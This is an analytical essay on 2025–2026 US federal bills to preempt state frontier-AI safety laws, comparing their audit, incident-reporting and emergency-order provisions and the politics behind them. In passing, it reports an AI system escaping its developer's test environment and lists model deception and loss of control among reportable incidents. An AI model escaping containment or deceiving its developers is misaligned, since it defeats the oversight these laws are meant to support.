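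His reply is convincing if the state laws stay in force in the meantime, because an idle federal agency would do little harm. It is much weaker if the same statute preempts those laws from the start, since developers might face less oversight than they do now. The argument for federal capacity doesn't require preemption, because Congress could fund CAISI and give it power to write rules without overriding any state law. Bullock himself opposed the June draft because its preemption went well beyond the one-to-one match he prefers.

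## What Congress has offered as state laws accumulated

In mid-2025, Republicans in Congress proposed to stop states from regulating AI without requiring anything of developers in return. By December 2026, three frontier bills would have let the government block dangerous models while leaving stronger state laws in place. California, New York and Illinois enacted their laws between those dates, so the terms offered in Congress improved as state laws accumulated. But some of the largest improvements came after July 2026, when no other state was enacting a frontier law.

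| Date | Proposal | State frontier laws signed by then | What developers would have to do | State law it would override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Moratorium in the budget bill | None | Nothing | Most laws specific to AI, for ten years (later cut to five) |
| Late 2025 | Attempt to use the annual defense bill | California | No agreed terms | State AI laws broadly |
| March 2026 | White House framework | California, New York | No bill text, only a request to Congress | Laws that "impose undue burdens" |
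| June 4, 2026 | Great American AI Act (draft) | California, New York | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents, hire licensed auditors | Laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, for three years |
| July 23, 2026 | FRONTIER Act | California, New York, Illinois | Much the same, with faster incident reports, and obey emergency orders | Laws on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, permanently |
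| September 2026 | Senate draft | Same three | Design products to prevent catastrophic risks, and accept that the government could block a release | State AI laws, with no published text to show which |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's draft | Same three | Less than under the FRONTIER Act | Some state laws |
| By December 4, 2026 | Revised FRONTIER Act | Same three | Undergo independent evaluations | No stronger state laws |
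| December 2026 | MONITOR Act | Same three | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | No stronger state laws |
| December 2026 | SAFE AI Act (draft) | Same three | Meet federal safety standards and admit government evaluators | No stronger state laws |

### Preemption with nothing in return

The 2025 moratorium would have covered state laws that "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that it exempted laws that made AI easier to adopt, and that its backers cut its length from ten years to five. The Senate then struck it 99 to 1, at a time when no state had enacted a frontier law.

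Republican leaders tried again to pass preemption in late 2025, after Newsom had signed SB 53. They tried to add it to the annual defense bill but gave up in December without finding terms that could pass. The White House turned to an executive order that month and sent Congress its framework in March 2026.

By March, California's law was in force and New York's governor had signed the RAISE Act, but the administration's position had hardly changed. Bullock writes that the administration had spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI and had dealt with the subject mainly by trying to preempt state safety laws.

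### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act on June 4 as a discussion draft, a text that sponsors publish for comment before they introduce a bill. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and then spent months looking for a Democrat to back a bill preempting state AI laws. Trahan made his effort bipartisan, though IAPP's *A View from DC* notes that neither held a leadership post on the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined the release.

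Most of the draft's 45 sections dealt with other subjects, such as AI education, research computing and notices to workers when AI contributed to mass layoffs. The frontier rules started from California's SB 53, and Bullock found some of the disclosure provisions "lifted almost verbatim" from it. The duties to publish a safety framework, report on each new model and report critical safety incidents were essentially California's, with the same $500 million revenue threshold for large developers.

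The sponsors changed some of what they copied. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the draft's definition of an incident did not require harm, so a developer would have had to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt. But the definition left out deception by a model, which the state laws cover. The draft also omitted New York's registration system and used California's 15-day reporting deadline instead of the 72 hours in New York and Illinois. It allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation and counted each day of a continuing violation separately.

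The draft's audits went further than any state's. Every six months, a large developer would have needed a licensed outside organization to check whether it was following its framework and whether the framework reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Illinois requires an auditor to check only compliance. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the draft would also have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, the federal testing center, whose appropriation was then $15 million. This funding and the Commerce Department's new power to write rules would have given the federal government abilities that the states mostly lacked.

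Bullock identified two weaknesses in these provisions. The draft protected whistleblowers only if they reported a violation of federal law, but a company can create a serious danger without breaking any law. The draft also left unclear what would happen if an auditor found a company's safeguards inadequate. CAISI could have fined a developer for refusing to hire an auditor or withholding records, but perhaps not for ignoring the auditor's advice. Trahan's office indicated it might fix both problems.

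In exchange, states would have lost the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years. The preemption would then have expired, which Trahan's office said would force Congress to stay engaged with the issue. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes the sponsors as arguing for uniform rules because companies build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all 50.

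Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws (SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315) and listed separately the laws it would preempt. Roll Call observed that the draft made no such distinction. Under the draft, California could no longer have enforced SB 53, although its attorney general could have opted into enforcing the federal rules. "Federalize" fairly described the provisions that Congress would have copied, but it obscured the fact that states could not have added to them.

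Even by Trahan's account, the trade went beyond frontier safety. The separate list included AB 2013, a California law that makes developers of any size publish summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, which makes large AI companies mark AI-generated images, audio and video. The draft would have replaced the marking requirement with voluntary standards. Smaller developers would have had no federal disclosure duty in place of AB 2013.

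Almost every organized group opposed some part of the draft. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake." ARI had begun running advertisements in Trahan's home state that week. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the focus on catastrophic risk but thought the draft gave too little protection to justify overriding state laws. The House Democrats' AI commission also opposed it, and Bullock quotes its complaint that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment."

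The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry groups also objected. On the day of the draft's release, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been skeptical of any strict requirements on companies. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought enacting it unchanged would do more harm than good.

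### What "specifically regulating" development would cover

Bullock objected mainly to the scope of the preemption. The draft barred states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." It defined development as what a developer does with a model before deployment, including choosing training objectives, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. Another clause preserved state laws on activities at or after deployment.

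No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating," so courts would have had to decide how broadly it applied. Bullock thought it was narrower than "relating to," which can cover any law with a connection to the subject, but broader than "expressly regulates," which covers only state laws that explicitly name the subject. The federal law on spam email uses the latter phrase. He expected courts to look at what a state law did in practice.

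He based this on cases such as *National Meat Association v. Harris*. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and California had banned the sale of certain pork instead. The Supreme Court held that the sales ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses, so federal law overrode it. By the same reasoning, a state could not escape preemption by writing a rule about deployment that companies could meet only by training their models differently.

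Bullock concluded that the draft would almost certainly override Colorado's new law on automated decisions and a Texas law that, among other things, forbids developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. He thought it might also override child safety laws for chatbots, such as Idaho's.

Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, considered the preemption extremely narrow. In *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, he argued that Bullock kept writing about "AI development" when the draft covered only the development of AI *models*. The draft defined a model as the set of numbers learned in training. A chatbot or a hiring tool is a system built around a model, and the company that builds it often hasn't trained a model itself.

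Chilson argued that "developers" in state laws usually means the builders of systems, and that the draft expressly preserved laws on systems. A chatbot company could comply with Idaho's law without retraining a model, by filtering outputs, adding parental controls and directing users in crisis to help. The Texas law bars civil penalties for a system that nobody has deployed. Chilson accepted that the draft would override the state frontier laws, and probably parts of AB 2013 and some California privacy rules on training.

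Chilson's reading is the better one for most existing laws, because the draft's definitions support the distinction he draws. Some laws would still be hard to classify, since many, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted, do not neatly separate development from deployment. If a chatbot law required a company to change how it tested or trained a model before release, a court could reasonably classify the law either way.

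Bullock was more persuasive about laws that states had not yet written. He expected that as AI became more dangerous, states would pass laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that had been politically unrealistic in 2026. Even on Chilson's reading, the draft would have preempted such laws if they dealt with frontier models. A state rule requiring developers to test a model and withhold it if it fails would regulate the decision to deploy, which the draft treated as part of development. New York could not have restored its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk.

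The dispute therefore mattered more to child safety groups than to AI safety advocates, whose laws the draft would have overridden on either reading. But it still affected whether those advocates could find allies for a deal. Bullock thought most of the AI safety community and some of the other groups would support the draft, or stop opposing it, if the narrow reading were clearly right. He suggested that the sponsors amend the text to settle the question.

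### The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July

Obernolte and Trahan largely did so seven weeks later. They took the frontier rules out of the June draft, revised them and introduced them as a separate bill on July 23. The *FRONTIER Act* (House of Representatives, 2026) limits preemption to outside audits, incident reports, and disclosures about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) describes this as matching preemption to the subjects the bill regulates, and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets.

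This was close to the one-to-one preemption that Bullock had recommended. States could have kept their laws on child safety, the use of AI and their own purchases of it. They could probably also have kept their whistleblower protections, since the July bill contained none and did not list whistleblowing among the subjects it preempted.

The sponsors also added provisions from state laws that they had left out in June. Developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident, as in New York and Illinois. Large developers would have had to register and name their owners, as in New York, or face a fine of $10,000 a day, ten times New York's fine. They would also have needed an annual compliance audit. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit," a phrase Bullock also quotes from the Illinois law.

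The bill's incident-reporting rules were stricter than those of all three states. It restored deception by a model to the list of reportable incidents, and would have required a report on any loss of control or unauthorized access to a model's weights, even if no one was injured. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach, which California's emergency office judged to be below the state's reporting threshold.

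The bill also defined large developers as those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, whereas SB 53 used $500 million in revenue in one year. A company that spent heavily on training but had modest sales might therefore have owed a safety framework under the federal bill but not under SB 53. The Commerce Department could have raised the bill's thresholds but not lowered them to cover smaller companies that turned out to be dangerous.

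The bill would have required licensed assessments for fewer companies than the June draft. Only very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have had to hire an organization to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. The bill defined adequate safeguards as those that made a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Other large developers would have faced the Illinois-style compliance audit instead of the more demanding review in the June draft.

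The July bill's main addition was a power, found in no state frontier law, to stop dangerous models. The commerce secretary could have suspended or restricted a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would have lasted up to 45 days. A final order would have lasted 90 days, and the secretary could have renewed it only with a new finding. Violations would have carried fines of up to $10 million a day, and people who willfully broke an order could have gone to prison for up to ten years.

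Other terms had worsened for safety advocates since June. The preemption no longer had an expiry date, and the bill authorized no equivalent of the $100 million a year for CAISI. Carson objected in ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that preemption would begin immediately, while the market for licensed assessors would take years to develop. Developers would have had up to a year to publish their first federal safety framework, so SB 53's framework requirement could have lapsed before the federal one began.

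ARI also warned that courts might apply the preemption to laws protecting patients and consumers. The wording gives this concern some support, because the clause on incident reports covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model," not just those that pose catastrophic risks. A developer might have used it to challenge a state rule requiring reports of errors by a medical AI model.

The bill would also have blocked the independent evaluations that the Massachusetts Senate approved. That vote came the day after Trahan, who represents the state in Congress, introduced the bill. The bill's federal assessments were comparable in some ways, but Massachusetts could not have required its own, more frequent ones.

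### The Senate and Anthropic drafts

The Senate talks reported in September involved Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to Stan's summary of a Reuters report, the proposal under discussion would have required developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could have blocked the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could have challenged its decisions in federal court.

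These terms went beyond transparency. Under a duty of care, the government could argue that a developer's safety plan was too lax even if the developer had published and followed it. The proposal was therefore closer to the ban on unreasonably risky releases that New York had dropped.

But the negotiators had not published any text, so advocates could not tell how much state law they would lose. The senators also disagreed about who should test the models. Klobuchar said any agreement had to require developers to work with government experts. Cruz had canceled a committee session on the bill before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

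Hashim judged Anthropic's October draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The Next Web reported that, under the draft, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and that Anthropic promised to rewrite the preemption clause after safety advocates objected. Anthropic had supported stricter state laws than most of its competitors had, so its draft is a reason not to assume that federal offers would keep improving.

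### The bills of late 2026

By December 4, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act so that it no longer overrode stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, had released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

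Hashim and colleagues rank the revised FRONTIER Act as the least prescriptive because it sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both bills would rely on independent organizations to evaluate models. The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before release or internal use.

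The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gained new capabilities and require human oversight of AI research, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Most of these measures would take effect after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

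These terms are much better for safety advocates than the June draft, but there is less evidence that Republicans would accept them. In June and July, Obernolte accepted new duties for developers in exchange for preemption. The revised FRONTIER Act has no Republican sponsor, though Trahan says she is still talking with Obernolte, and the MONITOR Act comes from a Democrat. These two bills show that their sponsors want strong rules without preemption. Only Maloy's support for the SAFE AI Act suggests that a Republican might accept such terms, and she is one of 435 House members.

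### Why the terms changed

The text copied from state laws is the clearest evidence that the states influenced Congress. The June draft drew on SB 53, and the July bill added provisions from New York and Illinois less than three weeks after Illinois enacted its law. But Congress could copy these provisions without giving advocates anything in return. The copying explains the federal bills' content better than it explains why Republicans agreed to sponsor them.

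Obernolte's change of position is stronger evidence of leverage. In 2025 he supported preemption with essentially nothing in return, and a year later he offered audits, federal rules and penalties in exchange for narrower preemption. He wanted a Democratic partner, and no Democrat was likely to give up state laws for nothing. Still, the 99 to 1 vote had already shown, before any state had enacted a frontier law, that Congress would not accept a moratorium on its own.

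The sponsors' explanations fit more than one account of why Congress took up the issue. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Scott Peters welcomed uniform rules "instead of a fifty-state patchwork." We would expect such remarks if state laws had pushed Congress to act. But supporters of preemption had complained about a patchwork before the frontier laws existed, so the complaint is little evidence of what those laws changed.

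Representative Erin Houchin, another Republican sponsor, pointed to an AI system that had escaped its developer's test environment that week. Peters also credited researchers, experts and civil society groups with improving the bill. This suggests that public criticism of the June draft helped narrow the preemption in July. The critics had state laws to defend, which gave them a reason to reject the draft and a specific change to demand.

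Anthropic's Mythos model is the strongest rival explanation. Trahan wrote that its hacking abilities motivated her to support the June draft. The timing also fits. By March 2026, two states had enacted frontier laws, but the White House was still mainly asking for preemption. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April, officials began discussing mandatory approval of new models, and Trump signed an order setting up voluntary government reviews shortly before the June draft appeared.

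However, growing leverage alone does not seem to explain how Mythos affected the two sponsors. Trahan already favored stronger oversight, and the model made her more willing to accept preemption to get it. A frightening new capability can therefore lead supporters of regulation to settle sooner, even as it leads opponents to offer more.

The June export-control order, in which the government used powers meant for other purposes to force Anthropic to withdraw a model, probably led to one of the rules in the July bill. That rule would have made the bill's emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Companies would have gained deadlines, a hearing and court review. The export-control order cannot explain the draft of the Great American AI Act, which appeared eight days before the government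 issued the order on June 12.

Bullock and Chilson, who disagreed about preemption, both thought the order had strengthened the case for legislation. Chilson saw more room than ever for a deal on model development. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the standoff as having affected AI politics in Washington and around the world. Developers now had a reason unrelated to state laws to want federal rules.

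Public opinion probably mattered too, but it is hard to tell when. In early December, Transformer, where Hashim and his colleagues write, published a poll in which voters wanted the next president to support slowing AI down. In the same series, Republican representative Nathaniel Moran argued that his party should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards if it wanted to win in 2028. The December poll cannot show that opinion changed between March and July, but it may help explain why members of both parties were more willing to support strict rules by the end of the year.

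The November midterms are a more direct explanation for why preemption disappeared. Democrats will control Congress from January, so they will no longer need Republican leaders to bring their bills to a vote. Trahan accepted preemption while working with Obernolte, then dropped it in a version that Obernolte has not formally joined. No state enacted another frontier law between July and December. The prospect of one in Massachusetts may have added some pressure, but the change in party control explains the late bills more easily.

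The state laws seem to have supplied most of Congress's disclosure text and given Obernolte a reason to make concessions in exchange for removing them. In 2026, Mythos and the export-control order probably made federal control over dangerous models seem more urgent, which helps explain why Congress proposed powers that no state frontier law contains. Without the state laws, Congress might still have proposed emergency orders, but the sponsors would have had less reason to combine them with a limit on state authority.

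### No bill has become law

None of these improvements binds a developer. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reported that many observers doubted the June draft would leave committee. The sponsors never introduced it as a whole. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on July 23. The bill had not moved further by September.

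Sponsors can add strong provisions more easily when a bill is far from passing. Companies have less reason to fight a clause that seems unlikely to become law, and party leaders do not yet have to find votes for it. The December bills may therefore become weaker as a vote nears. Unfinished bills expire when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so sponsors would have to reintroduce them under the new Democratic majorities.

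## The case for bargaining now

Some writers who want rules for frontier AI think safety advocates should trade away some state authority while companies still want that concession. Anton Leicht made the fullest case for this in two essays from autumn 2025, after California had enacted SB 53 but before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act.

The case rests on four claims. Advocates could lose the state laws and get nothing in return. Other worries about AI could push frontier risk aside. The industry's campaign money could make safety clauses easy to cut. And the longer a federal law is delayed, the longer the country goes without its rules.

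### Losing the state laws for nothing

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so he told federal agencies to put pressure on the states in other ways. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) required the attorney general to create a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws. It also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" ones.

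States on the list would lose their "non-deployment" funds from BEAD, a $42 billion federal broadband program. States could spend these funds on things other than building networks. Trump also told agencies to consider attaching conditions to other grants. A state with an offending law would have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce the law while it received the money. Congress had tried something similar in 2025. Bullock recounts that one version of the moratorium applied only to states that accepted new broadband funding.

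Two of Trump's instructions were especially relevant to transparency laws. Commerce had to look for state laws that might violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to disclose information. Once it published its list, the Federal Communications Commission would have 90 days to start considering a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. SB 53 and the RAISE Act were obvious candidates for Commerce's list because they consist largely of disclosure duties. S&P Global reported that two Republican House members, Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy, urged Commerce in February 2026 to include the RAISE Act in its review.

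The agencies were slow to act. The attorney general set up the task force on January 9 (Justice Department, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*, 2026), but Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in late April that agencies had not completed or announced three steps due on March 11. Commerce had published neither its list nor the notice on broadband money by June 22, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

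The broadband threat remained vague through the autumn. About $21 billion was left in the program in September, but the agency that runs it had delayed guidance on how states could use money for purposes other than construction (Roll Call, *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants*, 2026). Senators from both parties were still asking for that guidance on September 30 (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

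Funding conditions can still influence a state that opposes the administration. In November, California accepted $1.4 billion in broadband money over the objections of consumer advocates, who feared the conditions would effectively nullify the state's net neutrality law. That law stops internet providers from favoring some traffic. *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reported that the state still wanted to enforce it. Newsom's successor could face a similar choice over SB 53 if Commerce ever publishes its list.

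### The constitutional objections

Trump ordered the task force to argue, among other things, that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade among the states, and courts have long inferred that states may not interfere too much with that trade even when Congress has not acted. This principle is called the dormant Commerce Clause. Judges usually strike down a state law that favors local businesses over outsiders, but they usually uphold one that treats everyone alike unless its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits.

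For AI, the objection is that developers train one model for the whole country, so a rule made in Sacramento affects what people in Ohio can use. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs raised in very small pens, and almost all the farms affected were in other states. The justices held that changing how companies behave elsewhere was not enough alone to void the law.

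SB 53 looks easier to defend than the pork law. It treats developers inside and outside California alike, and complying with it mostly means publishing documents instead of changing a product. The matching laws in New York and Illinois also help. If one safety framework satisfies all three laws, a developer will struggle to show that their demands conflict. A stricter law would be at greater risk. If one state blocked a model's release, the developer might have to withhold the model everywhere, and a court could find that burden excessive.

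The First Amendment is probably a greater threat to a transparency law. Courts generally let governments require companies to disclose plain facts, but are more suspicious of laws that make companies state opinions on disputed subjects. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and policed categories such as hate speech. A developer could make a similar complaint about having to publish its views on catastrophic risk.

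A federal law would solve only the commerce problem, since the Constitution lets Congress regulate interstate trade. The First Amendment limits Congress as well as the states, so if courts decided that governments could not make developers publish safety frameworks, a federal copy of SB 53 would probably fail too. Advocates who settled because they feared such a ruling would therefore gain little protection against it.

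### The lawsuits so far

As of early December 2026, neither the Justice Department nor any developer appears to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois audit law. The department has supported xAI in two cases about other kinds of AI law.

In April the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes this as apparently the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since Trump's order. Colorado's law was also the only state AI law that Trump had named in the order, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department's announcement alleged that Colorado had violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences in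 how their products affect people of different races and sexes, while exempting some discrimination that promotes diversity. The announcement did not rely on interstate commerce, and the equal protection argument has no obvious application to a law about catastrophic risk.

In August the Justice Department backed xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on "nudify" tools, which use AI to make fake nude images of people. Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that a judge was considering whether to block the ban.

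Suits against the frontier laws may still come when the New York and Illinois laws begin to take effect on January 1. Companies can also sue before a law is enforced, as xAI did in Colorado less than three months before that state's law was due to start. But SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and its critics have not challenged it in court.

Colorado's experience shows that a state can give up a law before a court decides whether it is constitutional. When the Trump administration issued a proposal in July against state AI laws it considered ideological, Colorado had already repealed the law the proposal focused on (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). But some in Colorado were already trying to amend or delay the law before xAI sued, and California officials have shown no similar wish to abandon SB 53.

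Leicht did not rely much on the danger to the state laws. In *The Night Before Preemption* (November 2025), Leicht interpreted a leaked draft of the order as a "forcing function," a way to make Congress act by threatening a status quo that opponents of preemption found comfortable. On that reading, the order did poorly at first. Republicans failed to get preemption into the defense bill, and the missed deadlines then made the threat less believable.

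The midterms have since made it unlikely that Congress will override state laws before 2029 without offering anything in return. A court could still overturn them, but nobody can confidently estimate how likely that is. In the hypothetical bargaining example, advocates would accept a federal copy of SB 53 only if they thought the chance of keeping the state laws was below 40%. A year after the order, the chance looks considerably higher than 40%.

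### Competition from jobs and child safety

In his main argument, Leicht distinguished a narrow debate about AI from a broad one. In the narrow debate, safety advocates argue with "accelerationists," who want companies to develop AI quickly under few rules. In the broad debate, unions, parents and politicians of both parties argue about what AI is doing to ordinary life. Leicht expected that as AI became a mass political issue, public unease would strengthen safety advocates against accelerationists but make the whole narrow debate matter less.

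He reasoned that voters notice the effects of AI on their own lives, which in late 2025 meant threats to jobs and children, and that politicians respond directly to those fears. A legislator worried about teenagers using chatbots can write a rule about that, and gains little by adding a clause on biological weapons. Congress could therefore pass a lot of AI regulation without reducing catastrophic risk.

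Some safety advocates hoped to attach their ideas to popular bills. A child safety law might give CAISI, the federal testing center, more power, or a jobs law might make developers disclose more about their business. Leicht did not expect such clauses to survive final negotiations. He concluded that safety advocates and accelerationists were both losing influence and should settle with each other while they still had some.

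He also advised against waiting for the midterms. He thought the new Congress would be more partisan about AI, and that a safety bill with only Democratic support would fail in the Senate however well the party did. By November he was arguing that supporters of preemption were running out of time because opposing AI rules was becoming an electoral liability. Advocates could use delay to stop preemption, but he saw no way for delay to get them a frontier law. He thought even a "pyrrhic victory" might be better for them than adjournment.

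Trump's order gives this argument some support. He told his advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress that would spare lawful state child safety measures, but he made no such exception for frontier safety. Cruz's decision to put child safety ahead of the Senate frontier bill is also consistent with the argument.

But Leicht also predicted that "warning shots" (alarming events short of a catastrophe) would not be enough to produce frontier policy. Anthropic announced Mythos about five months after his second essay. According to Bullock, the White House then ordered voluntary reviews of new models, led by the National Security Agency.

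The bills of June, July and December all went well beyond what anyone in Congress had proposed when Leicht wrote, but Congress has not passed a federal statute. He is therefore still right only if "enough" means a statute rather than better offers. He expected events to influence policy mainly through voters, but Mythos alarmed national security officials, who did not need a public campaign to take it seriously. Advocates could not have counted on this in 2025, so settling then might have been reasonable even though waiting brought better proposals.

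Leicht thought preemption should extend beyond frontier safety, so that accelerationists would get something worth making concessions for. But if child safety groups and unions are gaining influence, they can block a deal that overrides laws they support. Bullock made this objection in July 2026, arguing that it made no political sense to preempt child safety laws with powerful supporters in exchange for a bill with strong frontier provisions and nothing on child safety.

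Leicht had expected some resistance. He thought sponsors could win over a lawmaker or two by adding provisions on those lawmakers' favorite issues, and that separate federal bills could deal with worries about children. He seems to have been too optimistic, since the Great American AI Act's section on layoffs did not win over the labor unions.

### Political spending

In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a super PAC that started with $100 million. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Leicht expected Leading the Future to copy Fairshake, a successful super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry.

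He thought Leading the Future could get results without defeating many candidates. Its staff could call congressional offices, mention the $100 million and list the safety groups they hoped the office was not talking to. Most members of Congress have no strong reason to risk an expensive primary over frontier safety, because few of their voters ask about it.

Public concern would protect other causes better than it would protect frontier AI safety. A super PAC would struggle to defeat a popular child safety bill, but it could get someone to remove an obscure clause about frontier models from the same bill. Leicht feared that child safety groups and unions would eventually notice that AI safety advocates attracted this kind of opposition, and stop inviting those advocates to meetings.

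Safety donors responded with a super PAC of their own. In November 2025, Leicht put the two sides' combined commitments at $150 million, which implies about $50 million for the safety side. He thought this money could offset much of Leading the Future's spending, but could not protect every lawmaker who preferred to stay out of the fight. It could also make voting for preemption politically dangerous. He reported that a key figure behind the safety PAC had compared such a vote to voting for the Iraq War.

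Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's Assembly sponsor, as its first target when he ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leicht found the choice puzzling. It gave Bores free national publicity, and Leicht thought it had quite plausibly guaranteed that Hochul would sign the act, because signing had become a way to stand up to big technology companies. Hochul signed it the following month, but only after legislators agreed to remove its strongest provision.

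In June 2026, Bores wrote in The Nation that a super PAC with money from technology billionaires was spending $10 million against him, and that the result would send a message to every other politician about taking on the industry (*Alex Bores*, 2026). A week later, he lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher (Strauss, *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat*, 2026).

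The loss is what we would expect if Leicht is right, but voters in one Manhattan primary had many other reasons for their choice. Results from more races give a better idea of what the money achieved. White's *Election results* tracks super PACs that focus on AI or cryptocurrency, which spent $133.8 million on the primaries for 88 of the seats up for election in November. They got the result they wanted in 80 seats, failed in four and had mixed results in four.

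This success rate overstates the money's power, because super PACs often support candidates who would have won anyway. For example, they spent $2.8 million in the primary to support Ritchie Torres, a sitting congressman from the Bronx. And although only 9% of the seats had failed or mixed results, 28% of the primary money went to the losing side, so the money probably did worse in expensive, competitive races.

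The general election results are harder to judge. On election night, 96% of the $112 million that White had counted was in races without a declared winner. Her totals also combine AI with cryptocurrency, so a good result for the super PACs may be weak evidence about AI.

The spending does not seem to have deterred sponsors of frontier bills. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with cosponsors from both parties one month after Bores lost, and the December bills were even stronger. But these sponsors are only a few members of Congress, and other offices may have stopped meeting safety groups without saying so. Leicht also expected the industry to attack safety clauses when a bill was close to passing, and no frontier bill has got that far.

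If the industry can remove a safety clause from any bill, it could also do so from a bill that came out of a bargain. Leicht's answer was to make the industry part of the deal. Firms such as Andreessen Horowitz could express mild reservations in public while telling congressional offices that they would not fight the deal. This might get a bill passed, but nobody could hold the firms to it afterward. They could help elect a Congress that weakened the federal rules but kept the preemption of state laws, and states could not then replace the lost protections.

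### The cost of delay

Leicht warned in 2025 that the next Congress, which meets in January 2027, was a long way off in AI model generations. Bullock's argument for building federal capacity early is another reason not to wait.

The harm from delay depends on which law advocates could have had. Ball's plan would have created no regulator of the kind Bullock wants, and developers were already publishing safety frameworks that covered the whole country, so advocates lost little by waiting for it. The Great American AI Act would have brought audits and a much larger CAISI, and delaying those by two or three years could matter a great deal. But the agency would still have needed time to write rules and license auditors before the law made anyone safer.

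### What advocates would settle for

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, published his plan in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* in autumn 2025. It would require developers that spend enough on AI research to disclose how they test for and reduce frontier risks. Developers of widely used language models would also have to publish a model specification, which explains how they want their models to behave, and describe any changes for children.

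In exchange, Congress would preempt state laws in Ball's four categories, which included disclosure mandates, but only if the laws were aimed at AI developers. States could still apply general laws, such as those on consumer protection, civil rights and privacy, and regulate how their own schools and health professionals used AI. The limits on states would expire after three years, but the federal transparency rules would be permanent.

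Ball's plan was better for safety advocates than SB 53 in at least one way. Because he counted research spending instead of revenue, his rules could cover a company years before it had a product. He wanted them to reach Safe Superintelligence, which spends heavily on research but plans to sell nothing until it has built a superintelligent system.

But unlike SB 53, his outline included no duty to report safety incidents and no protection for whistleblowers. His ban on state disclosure mandates might also have stopped California from requiring incident reports. The ban did not clearly cover audits or limits on releasing dangerous models, though, so states might have kept the power to pass stricter laws in those areas.

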